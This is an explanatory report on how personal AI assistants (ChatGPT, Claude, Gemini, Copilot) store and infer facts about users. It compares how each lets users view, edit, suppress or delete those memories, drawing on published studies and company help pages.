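# Correcting what personal AI assistants remember and infer about their users

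## What a personal assistant stores and infers about its user

A personal AI assistant is a chatbot that carries information about its user from one conversation into the next. OpenAI's ChatGPT has done this since 2024, and Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot now do it too. A user who once mentioned being vegetarian gets meatless recipes months later without repeating it. An assistant can also carry over mistakes, such as an old address or a conclusion about the user's health that the user never stated and would reject. How easily the user can find, change or delete a mistake depends on where the assistant stores it and how it got there.

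### Why an assistant needs stored text

Each of these assistants runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and generates a reply. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and a conversation does not change them. The model also retains nothing between requests. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". The model can therefore follow a conversation only if it receives the earlier messages again with each request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that, by default, developers who build on Claude resend the whole conversation with every new message. Anthropic is testing an option that instead stores the conversation on its own servers and deletes it within an hour of its last use.

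Assistants carry memory across conversations by adding stored facts to the model's input. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models handle stored facts about users, describes the simplest version. The user's memory is a set of statements in ordinary language, M = {m₁, …, mₙ}. When the user sends a new question q, the assistant joins the two into one input, p = [M ‖ q], and the model generates its answer from p. Other designs first search the store and insert only what seems relevant. Either way, the model receives each remembered fact as a line of text, in the same form whether it is right or wrong.

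Stored statements can also affect answers to which they are irrelevant. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described asking ChatGPT for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume and getting one with a "Half Moon Bay" sign he hadn't requested. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT cited the setting of his photo and his earlier mention of being in Half Moon Bay. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on cases they had selected to provoke this kind of error, and the median model failed on 53% of them. Because of that selection, the figure doesn't show how often such errors occur in everyday use. But it does mean that a false entry about a user's health can affect conversations about other subjects.

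### Where the information sits

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts memory into three forms: text, changes to a model's weights, and the numerical states inside a model while it runs. Most of what a consumer assistant holds about a person is text. This text is stored in several places, and the user wrote only some of it.

A personal assistant's most obvious store of information about its user is the chat history, the saved text of past conversations. The assistant may also draw on the user's files and email. For example, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files in the user's Library (a store for uploads) and connected apps such as Gmail among ChatGPT's sources. An assistant's memory can therefore include information the user never typed into a chat. Disconnecting an app stops further access to it, but past conversations that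 already used its content remain.

The assistant writes other records itself. A saved memory is a short, separate entry about the user, which the assistant writes on request or on its own initiative. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes Claude's entries as topics that the user can open and read. A synthesized profile is a longer description that a background process builds from many conversations and keeps revising. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the current version of ChatGPT's profile, gives the example of a trip to Singapore planned for July, which the process rewrites as a trip the user took once the month has passed. The user sees part of the profile on a page called the memory summary. Unlike a saved memory, which mostly stays as written, a profile can change from one week to the next without the user doing anything.

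An assistant may also keep copies of chats for technical reasons. One such copy is a search index, a reworked version of the text that makes it faster to find the right passage among thousands of chats. Claude searches past chats by retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching relevant passages and adding them to the model's input. In the experimental memory system that *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) uses for its tests, an outdated fact drops out of the index, so the assistant no longer finds it, but the fact stays on file as history. Providers also keep logs. When a user deletes a saved memory, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days, which it says is for safety and debugging.

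The assistant also holds information about its user in two forms that are not readable text. First, if the owner of a personal ChatGPT account leaves the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information for training. Whatever the model learns from them is spread across its weights, where there is no entry to open or remove. Business and school accounts are excluded by default. Second, during any conversation the model makes guesses about the user, such as their age or education, which may never appear in writing. The term "user model" covers everything the assistant stores or infers about the user, including old chats and these temporary guesses.

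### What the user disclosed and what the system concluded

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps by which an assistant arrives at a statement about someone. The assistant first extracts facts that the user gave, then uses them to make inferences, which are conclusions about the user that the user did not state. In the paper's example, Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave from her manager. She has disclosed that she wants sick leave. A model could plausibly infer her position at work, how she gets on with her manager and what her health is like from the request, using general knowledge about offices and how people write in them.

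Monteiro and colleagues use the word "memory" only for extracted facts, but the memories assistants actually save also include inferences. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,050 saved memories from the ChatGPT records of 80 volunteers and used another language model to grade each one against what the user had written. It rated 77% as stated outright or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. For example, when one volunteer asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which was rated as weakly supported. Some of the unsupported entries probably came from uploaded files that the grader did not have.

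A memory entry can also mislead by restating a temporary condition as a lasting one. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 ChatGPT memory entries from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In some, a question about a passing health complaint had become a description such as "experiences a persistent dry cough". These examples were selected, so they do not establish how common the problem is, and their identifying details were replaced with made-up ones.

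Users rarely ask for these entries. Dash and colleagues found an explicit request behind only 4% of them, and Zaman and Hoque behind 4.64%. Both teams studied ChatGPT's older saved-memory design and looked for phrases such as "remember this". They will have missed requests worded differently, but too few to account for the other 95% or more of entries. Users who want to correct an entry therefore usually have to find out first that it exists.

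An assistant can also attribute a fact to the wrong person, an error Deng and Sinchaisri call misattribution. They found that it can persist even after every outdated fact is removed from retrieval. In 145 of the 223 test queries involving a first name shared by two or more people, the model's input still included a fact about the wrong person. Often the input also included the right fact, ranked first. They did not measure a related mistake, confusing a user with a member of the user's family.

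### Four ways to correct a record

An invented example of that mistake helps to distinguish four acts that users and companies tend to confuse. A user asks an assistant how long an open insulin pen keeps outside the fridge, and a few days later asks for low-sugar recipes. Both questions are for the user's father, who has diabetes, but the assistant writes the saved memory "User has diabetes." A background process then adds to the synthesized profile that the user cooks low-sugar meals to manage the condition. The user's mailbox, which is connected to the assistant, also contains a pharmacy's reminder about the father's prescription.

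By default, Claude should not save such an entry, since Anthropic leaves health out of memory unless the user opts in. Dash and colleagues found health details in the memories that ChatGPT's older design had saved for 35% of their participants, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked.

Editing means changing the entry, in this case to "User's father has diabetes". It is the only one of the four acts that leaves the assistant better informed. How well it works depends partly on how the system classifies the change. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a correction, where the old statement was wrong, from an update, where the old statement was once true but has been replaced by something newer. A system that treats every change as an update could record that the user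 used to have diabetes. The edit also changes only that entry. The profile keeps its sentence about managing the condition until the background process next revises it, and that process may be working from the same two chats that produced the error.

With suppression, the user tells the assistant not to mention or use something that stays stored. ChatGPT's memory summary has a "Don't mention this again" control, which OpenAI states reduces future references without deleting the source. Replies would stop bringing up diabetes, but the false claim that the user has it would remain stored. Suppression may be all the user wants when a fact is true but unwelcome. Nguyen and colleagues use "forget" to mean making a memory less likely to surface while some version of it survives, but a person who tells an assistant to forget something most likely expects it to be gone.

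Deleting a record goes further but does not fully correct the error. When the user removes "User has diabetes" from the list of saved memories, that entry no longer reaches the model, but the profile sentence, the two chats and the pharmacy's email remain. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat leaves the saved memory that came from it. Nguyen and colleagues note the same problem for profiles, where a claim can stay active after the conversation that supported it is gone. Deletion also does not record that it is the father who has diabetes, so the next question about insulin could produce the same false entry.

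The most thorough option is to delete every source of the fact. For ChatGPT, OpenAI tells users to go through the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, Library files and connected apps. In the example, that means removing the entry and the profile sentence, deleting both chats, and either deleting the pharmacy's email or disconnecting the mailbox. The user also loses the storage advice and the recipes. Logs may remain for some weeks afterward, and if the chats have already been used in training, deleting them does not undo their effect on the model's weights.

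People do not all want the same one of these. When Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a model had drawn from their own chats, some participants wanted misleading ones corrected or removed. Others accepted that an accurate inference existed and wanted to limit who else could use it. A control that serves one of these wishes can fail the other completely, which makes a button marked "remove" hard to judge by its label. Five questions are more use, and they apply to any correction in any assistant:

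1. Can the user see the entry? Somebody who never learns that an assistant has recorded them as diabetic has no occasion to object.
2. Does the change reach every copy? The false claim in the example sits in a saved memory and in a profile, and possibly in an index and a log as well.
3. Does it survive later rewriting? A background process that revises the profile next month may keep the user's correction, or it may write over it.
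4. Can the fact be worked out again? Even with the entry gone, a question about insulin and a request for low-sugar recipes point in the same direction as before.
5. Can anyone check? An assistant that has stopped mentioning diabetes may have lost the record, or may only be leaving it out of its replies.

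## ChatGPT: saved memories, chat history and the memory summary

OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice since 2024. Each time, a background process took over more of deciding what to remember, which changed what users could do about mistakes. Memory was originally a list of notes. ChatGPT did not read old chats, so a user who deleted a wrong note could expect it to stay gone unless the subject came up again. ChatGPT now reads old chats and can pick up the same wrong claim from them after the user deletes it.

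### The list of 2024

OpenAI began testing memory on a small share of accounts in February 2024 and launched it that April. ChatGPT wrote its saved memories with a tool called "bio", a function the model could call during a conversation. Dash and colleagues used the records bio left to trace how it worked. The user sent a message, the model passed bio a short statement about the user, and bio added it to the account's list. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads personalization at OpenAI, compared this version to a notebook.

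Users who checked the list could easily correct it by opening it in the settings and deleting a line. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), entries were not linked to particular conversations, so deleting a chat did not delete them. In September 2024 OpenAI added a "Memory updated" notice, which appeared in the conversation and led to the list. The notice gave users a chance to catch a wrong entry as soon as ChatGPT wrote it, but Zaman and Hoque found in their own trials that ChatGPT saved some entries without showing the notice.

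### The hidden profile of 2025

On April 10, 2025, ChatGPT began drawing on all of a paying user's past conversations. Free users got a lighter version in June, which OpenAI said gave short-term continuity. A new background process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", produced a synthesized profile of the user. Saved memories continued alongside this profile, and the settings had a switch for each, "Reference saved memories" and "Reference chat history". Users could turn the profile off but had no page where they could read it. OpenAI suggested that they ask ChatGPT what it contained.

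Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, used a prompt that another user had shared to ask ChatGPT for the full text under four headings. It returned a long profile of him, covering the programming languages he worked in, his interest in AI's energy use and his fondness for pelicans. The profile also included figures on how he used the product, such as a rating of 9 of his last 121 messages as "bad interaction quality". Some statements included supporting evidence. The one placing him in Half Moon Bay, California, listed the subjects that had led him to mention the town and the months when he had done so. What a model prints on request isn't proof of what the system stores, but Willison recognised himself in the profile. It also fitted the conclusion Johann Rehberger had reached after investigating the feature, that ChatGPT keeps a summary of past conversations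 and inserts it into every new chat.

Willison objected to the loss of control. He could browse the old notes and delete any that got in the way, but he could not remove individual claims from the profile. Information from earlier chats had already spoiled one of his tests. He asked ChatGPT to work out where a photograph was taken, then realised that it had his home town from those chats and had to start again. He conceded that the process selected sensible information to keep.

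He found two ways to avoid this, turning the feature off and archiving a chat so that it would stop influencing others. In August 2025 OpenAI added a third, project-only memory, which he had asked for in May. Willison (2025) explained in *ChatGPT release notes* that chats inside such a project can draw on one another but not on saved memories from outside it, and nothing carries over to chats elsewhere. This stops a mistake from spreading beyond the project but does not remove it.

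### The rewritten profile of 2026

On June 4, 2026, OpenAI released a version of dreaming that can work without the list of saved memories, which the 2025 version needed. Paying users in the United States got it first. OpenAI had cut the computing power needed to serve it to free users to about a fifth of the earlier level, and planned to extend it to them within weeks. ChatGPT now keeps a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel instead of a list of bullet points, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. Users can type corrections to the profile on the memory summary page.

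OpenAI justifies the change by arguing that lists of memories go out of date. In an FAQ quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*, the company described a list containing both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Each was true when ChatGPT saved it, and only the user could determine which still applied. Few people will do that for a list they mostly didn't write. A process that rereads the chats can detect that the injury came after the training plan and update the profile. Automatic rewriting is probably better than a delete button for correcting outdated facts, since the user doesn't have to find the error first.

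OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries facts forward from earlier chats, follows the user's preferences and constraints, and stays current as time passes. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT has improved on all three. Its success rate for recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 design to 67.9% with the 2025 design and 82.8% with the current one. For following preferences, The Decoder and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* together give 31.4%, 55.3% and 71.3%. On questions whose right answer changes over time, the rate rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%, so ChatGPT still gets about a quarter of them wrong.

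None of these tests measures whether a correction or deletion lasts. The preference test comes closest, because OpenAI counts an instruction such as "don't bring up Stan again" as a preference, but a system could follow that instruction while keeping everything it had on Stan. In the recall test, as OpenAI describes it, the model succeeds when it correctly uses a relevant fact from the user's past. An answer would therefore count as a success even if the user had deleted that fact and the background process had found it again in an old chat.

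### Users who wanted their list back

Some people who had used saved memories for something other than facts about themselves also objected to the new design. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user called Deltarune argued that a summary cannot keep exact details, exceptions and priorities the way an explicit entry can. One person replied that they had stored working rules in the list, such as having ChatGPT patch a draft instead of rewriting it. When a rule was wrong or out of date, they could find and fix that entry. With the summary, they could no longer tell what ChatGPT had on file and what it was inferring. Another participant warned that detailed notes on medication and follow-up dates could shrink to a line saying that the user has insomnia and takes something for it.

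Someone signing as "Mark G." replied on OpenAI's behalf that the summary was not meant to replace saved memories. OpenAI lets users switch back to the old list, now called "legacy saved memories", where the option is available. Some who switched back wrote in the forum thread *Restore “Reference Chat History” Toggle When Using Saved Memories* that the separate setting for chat history had disappeared, so they could no longer keep their saved memories while stopping ChatGPT from reading old chats. One of them said that OpenAI's support staff had eventually agreed that the option should be there. As a workaround, another told ChatGPT to treat every conversation as isolated, but still found details from unrelated chats turning up.

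These anecdotes come from people annoyed enough to post, so they don't show how many users had the same trouble. But the posters make a sound distinction between memories that should be updated and memories that should not. A memory about a trip to Singapore should change tense when the trip is over, while a rule about how to edit drafts, or a correction the user has made by hand, should stay exactly as written. This matches OpenAI's own advice. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends saved memories for anything a user wants ChatGPT always to keep in mind, because ChatGPT does not retain every detail of past chats. Several posters asked for a way to pin an entry so that the background process could not merge or reword it, but the controls OpenAI describes do not include one.

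### What each control removes

The controls a user sees depend on the plan, the region and whether the account uses the 2026 design or the older list. The table lists the main controls as OpenAI describes them. The details on deleted chats come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves | Stated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting text in the memory summary | The old wording | The chats, files or emails behind it | Updates "can take time" |
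| "Don't mention this again" | Nothing; ChatGPT refers to the subject less | The original source | None given |
| Deleting an item from the summary | That item | The original source | Deletion "can take time" |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information shown in the summary | Past chats | Deletion "can take time" |
| Turning Memory off | Nothing from the chat history | Past chats | None given |
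| Turning off "Reference chat history" | What ChatGPT remembered from past chats | The chats and all saved memories | Up to 30 days |
| Turning off "Reference saved memories" | Nothing from the list; it also turns off "Reference chat history" | The saved entries | None given for the list |
| Deleting a saved memory | The entry | Mentions of the same fact in chats | A log may remain for up to 30 days |
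| Deleting a chat | The chat, from view at once | Saved memories that came from it | Permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions |

The exceptions in the last row are chats that OpenAI must keep longer for security or legal reasons, and chats it had already unlinked from the user's account. Users cannot recover deleted chats. Because of the delays, someone who deletes a fact on Monday and still gets it in an answer on Tuesday can't tell whether the deletion failed or is still being processed.

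The option to delete single items from the summary was added on June 12, eight days after the launch, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), a log of changes to the product. OpenAI's help page is not entirely clear about this option. OpenAI tells users there to delete an item from the summary, but its list of what they can do in the summary includes only corrections, "Don't mention this again" and the option to delete everything and turn Memory off.

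OpenAI describes the option to delete everything as deleting the remembered information "shown in the summary", but states on the same page that the summary does not show everything. OpenAI doesn't explain there what happens to the rest.

Archiving a chat no longer seems to be the solution Willison thought it was in 2025. OpenAI now lists archived chats among the places a user must clear to remove a fact, and archiving doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps a chat.

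Other controls work only in advance. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat creates no memories, although it can use existing ones if the user picks the personalized setting at the start, and OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and ChatGPT may draw on it. Locking a chat has a similar effect for messages sent while the lock is on. ChatGPT keeps what it remembered before the lock, and after a permanent unlock the whole conversation may feed into memory again.

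### How a deleted memory can return

The mistaken entry "User has diabetes", which came from two chats about the user's father, shows how these pieces fit together.

1. The user finds the entry and deletes it. ChatGPT stops using it.
2. Both chats stay in the history.
3. Later the background process goes through the history to update the profile. It comes across the insulin question and the recipes, the same evidence that led to the error before.
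4. The process concludes again that the user has diabetes and writes it into the profile. If the user goes back to the list of saved memories to check, the entry is still gone.

This sequence follows from what OpenAI says about each part, though OpenAI doesn't describe the whole sequence in one place. The last step is not certain, and it would be unlikely if the process kept a record of claims the user had rejected and checked new text against it. OpenAI hasn't said whether it does. But OpenAI advises users to delete the original chat as well as the saved memory, which would be unnecessary if deleting the memory were enough. An audit of five commercial assistants measured how often deleted facts resurface.

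OpenAI lets users delete a saved memory by asking ChatGPT to forget it, but this can add to the problem. A user who types "forget that I have diabetes" to remove a false memory has now stated the false claim in a chat that stays in the history. Deleting the entry in the settings avoids this.

Turning Memory off and on again can have the same result on a larger scale. OpenAI warns that after Memory comes back on, ChatGPT may create new remembered information from the chats still in the history. This also applies to users who chose "Delete and turn off memory" to start afresh, because that option deletes the profile but not the chats. The new profile may differ from the old one, since ChatGPT selects what seems relevant at the time, but it could well repeat an old mistake. It may also lack the user's corrections, because those typed into the summary page are not part of any chat, and a process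 that rebuilds the profile from chats alone would not include them.

To start over completely, a user would have to delete the chats too, and lose everything useful in them. The other option is to leave Memory off, though even then OpenAI still uses some personal context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

### What the summary leaves out

All of this assumes that the user has noticed the mistake. The memory summary makes that easier than in 2025, when the profile had no page of its own. But OpenAI calls the summary a high-level view and says it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources that are not displayed individually. A user who finds no mention of diabetes there therefore can't be sure that ChatGPT hasn't stored or inferred something about it. The "unsuitable" category is the most awkward because OpenAI does not define it, and it could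 easily include sensitive inferences.

OpenAI offers two ways to look further. One is to ask ChatGPT, which the company recommends for anyone who wants more on a particular subject. However, the reply can cover only what the system has put into the model's input for that conversation. ChatGPT looks for relevant context only when it is likely to improve a response, so a broad question such as "what do you know about me?" may not bring up everything. If Rehberger was right, Willison's prompt worked in 2025 because the entire profile was in the input of every chat.

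The other is a panel called Sources, which may appear below an answer that used personal context. It can list the past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed to the answer. The user can open the item, mark it as irrelevant or, in some cases, correct or delete it there. This is the most useful control OpenAI has added for fixing errors, because it links a wrong answer to the record behind it, which the user can then remove. In the example, it might lead the user to the chat about the insulin pen. But Sources may not show every factor either, and it helps only after the mistake has affected an answer.

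### What donated records show

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a count of the 2026 design's errors. The best available evidence still comes from Dash and colleagues and from Zaman and Hoque, who studied the older saved memories. Both teams searched volunteers' data exports for entries that the bio tool had written. Dash and colleagues found 2,050 entries from 65 of their 80 participants, most of them in Europe and the United States.

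OpenAI now says the old system relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. Users had asked for only 4% of these entries, however, so if the system did rely on strong cues, they were seldom instructions.

Of the entries, 28% held personal data as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines it, and 7% held data in its specially protected categories, such as health or religion. Among participants, 54% had at least one entry of the protected kind. These shares are approximate, because the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the entries, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. They also found psychological content in 52% of entries. Most of this content was not very intimate, because the category includes any statement of what a person wants or prefers, and such desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries. Some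 entries were more personal, such as one recording a user's fear of failure in career decisions.

The paper defines grounding as the fraction of a memory entry's words that also appear in the text the researchers compared it with, and the average is 84%. The abstract describes this figure as the share of memories grounded in what users said, but the other 16% is not a separate group of invented memories. The unmatched words may be harmless. Many entries begin with "User", which people rarely call themselves, and a paraphrase will always contain some words that the original did not.

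A bigger weakness of the 84% figure is that the comparison text included ChatGPT's own earlier memories. The average overlap was 47% when each entry was compared only with the message that triggered it. It rose to 63% when the researchers added the user's earlier messages from the same conversation, to 70% when they added the memories from that conversation, and to 84% only when they added the rest of the user's history, including past memories. They suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones, but the rise doesn't prove this, because stock phrases repeated across entries would also increase the overlap. If they are right, a user who deletes a wrong entry after a few months may find that ChatGPT has already based other entries on it.

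Shared words also can't show that an entry is true. "User has diabetes" shares two of its three words with the message "my father has diabetes". An AI judge's ratings are a better guide to errors because they take meaning into account. The judge rated 9% of entries as weakly supported or unsupported. But here, too, it could accept an earlier memory as support. When it was given only the message that had triggered the entry, its average rating fell from 4.25 to 3.4 out of 5. Some of that drop doesn't reflect errors, since a memory can be based on something the user said ten messages earlier.

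The 7,051 entries that Zaman and Hoque examined came from 766 people and run up to February 2026. Users had asked ChatGPT to remember almost none of them, which Zaman and Hoque present as contradicting OpenAI's help page, where users were told that they were in control of what ChatGPT remembers. This is only partly fair, because a copy of the page that Dash and colleagues saved in January 2026 also stated that ChatGPT might save useful details without the user asking. But the page defined saved memories as details the user had told ChatGPT to remember, and very few of the entries fit that definition.

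Zaman and Hoque's findings on health are harder to use. A language model labelled 41% of the memory entries as disclosing health information, under a broad definition that includes someone's age or occupation when given as context for a medical question. The same model gave 82% of the entries the lowest risk score, which the instructions reserved for text without personal health data. The two figures add up to well over 100%, so the model must have applied the categories inconsistently, and the true share of entries disclosing health information could be nearer 18%. Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory makes health risks worse. Their examples of passing complaints recorded as lasting ones support this, but their totals don't show that memory concentrates the most sensitive material, since 3.63% of entries and 3.62% of conversations got a high or extreme risk score.

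The audit method could also miss errors that need correcting, because its instructions were for the model to assume that any symptom or drug a user mentioned was the user's own unless the user explicitly said otherwise. The same assumption produces "User has diabetes" in the example, so the audit could not catch that error and would count the entry as a genuine disclosure.

The finding that ChatGPT decides what to remember almost certainly applies to the current design, since a process that runs in the background needs no request. The exact share of unrequested entries, 95% or 96%, does not apply, because it depends on matching each entry to the message before it, and a profile drawn from many chats has no single message behind it. The shares of personal and sensitive content could have risen or fallen, and so could the error rate. A process that reads many conversations has more evidence,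 and a later chat might show that it is the father who has diabetes, but the process also has more opportunities to combine unrelated details into a false conclusion.

OpenAI has also changed its wording on sensitive information. It used to assure users that ChatGPT avoids saving such information unless asked. On its current help page, it warns that sensitive information can appear in Memory if users share it, and advises them to review their settings. The new memory is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, and OpenAI tells organisations that turn it on not to enter patients' health information while using it.

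Repeating the two studies on the new design may not be possible. Both relied on the individual memory entries in ChatGPT's data export, and as far as Zaman and Hoque know, the current export no longer contains them. Volunteers can still donate their chats, but without those entries, researchers can compare the chats only with the summary page.

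## Claude, Gemini and Copilot: other designs for viewing and changing memory

In June 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's list of memories with a profile that a background process keeps rewriting. Two months later, Anthropic made roughly the opposite change to Claude. Claude used to produce a daily summary of a user's conversations. Since August 25 it has kept short files on separate topics, which the user can open and correct, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Google and Microsoft have chosen designs between these two.

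### Claude's topic files

Claude writes to its memory files during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts from the new date. The user can open each topic in the settings and reword or delete it, or ask Claude in a chat to make the change. Anthropic states on its help page, as of November 23, 2026, that everything Claude remembers appears in this list of topics. A Claude user who finds no mention of diabetes in the list therefore has better reason than a ChatGPT user to conclude that no such entry exists.

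The old design's one advantage was that deleting a chat also removed its content from Claude's summary, because Claude updated the summary within 24 hours of any change to the chats. Deleting a chat doesn't remove its entries from the topic files, so the user has to find and delete them separately. Only a small number of business customers still have the old design.

Deleting an entry doesn't delete the chat it came from either, and on paid plans Claude can search past chats. Claude cites the chats it uses and lets users delete them on the spot. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude might save a deleted fact again after finding it in a search. But Anthropic describes no process that rereads the whole history, so a deleted mistake has fewer ways to return than in ChatGPT.

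Users who let Claude save health details and other sensitive information see a notice above the message box each time it saves some. In the example of the father's insulin, the notice would let the user catch "User has diabetes" right away. Turning the setting off removes the sensitive entries. Claude never saves some kinds of information, such as criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks. These limits apply to memory entries, not to chats.

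### Gemini's memory summary

Gemini began using past chats automatically in August 2025, with the setting on by default (9to5Google, 2025). Users could view, edit and delete the entries they had asked it to keep (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*), but they couldn't directly see what Gemini had picked up by itself. Google started to release a page that shows this, called Memory summary, in November 2026, according to Infobae's *La nueva función Memory de Gemini permite ver y borrar lo que* (2026).

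Gemini's memory page sorts details under headings such as work, relationships and interests. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes an editing mode that resembles an ordinary document. The user can rewrite or delete any line, or type an instruction and let Gemini make the change. A separate memory history lists changes and when they happened, which could help someone whose correction later disappears. Anthropic describes no similar feature for Claude.

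Gemini generates its memory summary when the user opens it and includes only the major details. The user is therefore reading a description of the memory, but editing it does change the memory itself. TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* reports that Gemini had mixed up the reviewer's real interests with experiments they had run on it. The reviewer could correct this on the page, but removing a line there doesn't delete the original chat.

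Google advised users to remove facts at their source before the page existed. Under the May 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, users must delete a past chat to stop Gemini from using it to personalise answers. If the fact is also in a connected app such as Gmail, Google tells them to disconnect the app too, because Gemini could find the fact again in whichever source remains. Deleting only the email, such as the pharmacy's reminder in the insulin example, might also work, but the change may take days to reach Gemini.

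Google has people review a sample of Gemini chats and keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, according to the October 2026 version of its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, so Gemini presumably doesn't use them in its memory of the user, but they still contain what the user wrote.

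Many people can't open Memory summary. Infobae reported that Google officially limited it to adult subscribers in the United States, although the page also opened in tests abroad on a free account. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja zdradza, co o tobie wie. Teraz możesz edytować jej pamięć* describes wider availability but lists the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria as excluded. Google mentions Memory summary in its answer about correcting inaccurate data under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but most of the people that regulation protects don't have the page.

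### Copilot's two stores

Microsoft's controls differ between personal accounts and work or school accounts. In the older app for personal accounts, users had to ask Copilot "What do you know about me?" to see its memory. Microsoft told them to ask again to check that a deletion had worked, but Copilot's answer could omit memories it still held. The version released on August 18, 2026 has a list of saved memories, which users can delete one at a time or all together. A wrong entry can also affect which ads a user sees, since personalised ads in Copilot may draw on saved memories and chat history.

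For work and school accounts, Copilot keeps saved memories separate from details it has inferred from the chat history. When something seems worth saving, Copilot asks the user first, according to Microsoft's instructions as of October 2026. It later merges related entries and updates old ones by itself. The instructions describe a delete button for each entry but no edit button, so someone who wants to change "User has diabetes" to "User's father has diabetes" would have to delete the entry and tell Copilot the correct version.

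The inferred details are harder to correct. In February 2026, Microsoft advised users who wanted to remove something completely to delete the saved memory and then either turn off personalisation from chat history or contact their IT administrator. Turning off personalisation discards every inference, including the correct ones. A help page from May 2026, when the feature was still in preview, gives a narrower method. If the user deletes all the chats in which a piece of information was shared or referenced, Microsoft removes it from the inferred details within seven days. Those chats probably include any later ones in which Copilot itself brought up the diabetes.

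Administrators can do more with Copilot's memories than users can. The memories, including inferred ones, sit in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, where administrators can search, export and delete them. An employer can therefore read Copilot's conclusions about an employee, even though Microsoft gives the employee no page for viewing them.

### The controls side by side

The table shows how users can view and change memory in each assistant, with the date of the main help pages used as sources. Entries marked "not stated" are points that Microsoft's privacy page for the new personal app does not specify.

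| Assistant | What it stores | What the user sees | Direct editing | Effect of deleting a source chat | How long that takes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (November 2026) | Topic files and chats | The stored text | Yes, or by asking | None on the topic files | Does not apply | Entries made from the chat; content flagged for safety or kept for legal reasons |
| Gemini (May to November 2026) | Entries saved on request, a profile drawn from chats and connected apps, and chats | The saved entries, and a summary of the profile | Yes, or by asking | Gemini stops personalising from that chat | No period given; changes in connected apps can take days | Copies in connected apps; human-reviewed chats for up to three years |
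| Copilot, personal account (August 2026) | Saved memories and chats | A list of saved memories | Only deletion described | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Copilot, work or school account (February to October 2026) | Saved memories, inferred details and chats | A list of saved memories, but no list of inferred details | Only deletion described | Inferred details go once all chats with the information are gone | Within seven days | Saved memories made from the chat |

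### Turning memory off

The switch for turning memory off looks similar in each product but works differently. Gemini stops learning new facts and keeps the old ones. Claude lets users either pause memory, which keeps the entries but stops using them, or reset it, which permanently deletes them. After a reset Claude starts from scratch, and it never adds conversations held during a pause. ChatGPT, by contrast, may rebuild its memory from old chats.

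Copilot for work and school accounts keeps existing saved memories when the user turns the feature off. When the user turns off the chat history setting, Copilot deletes its inferences from past chats after 30 days, but Microsoft cancels the deletion if the user turns the setting back on within that time. Someone who turns it back on after a week to check whether a false inference has gone would therefore stop that inference from being deleted.

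Anthropic changed what happens when an organisation turns memory off for everyone. At the end of August 2026, turning it off immediately deleted all members' entries, as Anthropic warned at the time. By late November the entries were kept, and Claude could use them again if an owner turned memory back on. This protects people from losing months of notes because of an administrator's decision. But members can't view or delete their entries while memory is off, so an employee who knows that one is wrong can't correct it until then.

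### A file to maintain or a profile that maintains itself

A readable file lets the user correct a mistake exactly. The user can type "User's father has diabetes", reopen the file next month and see whether those words are still there. But the file needs upkeep. A file about an old job may stay until somebody notices it, even if the user deletes the chats about that job. Claude does some of this upkeep by updating topics as the user talks, so it could also reword an entry the user has corrected. Anthropic describes no way to lock an entry.

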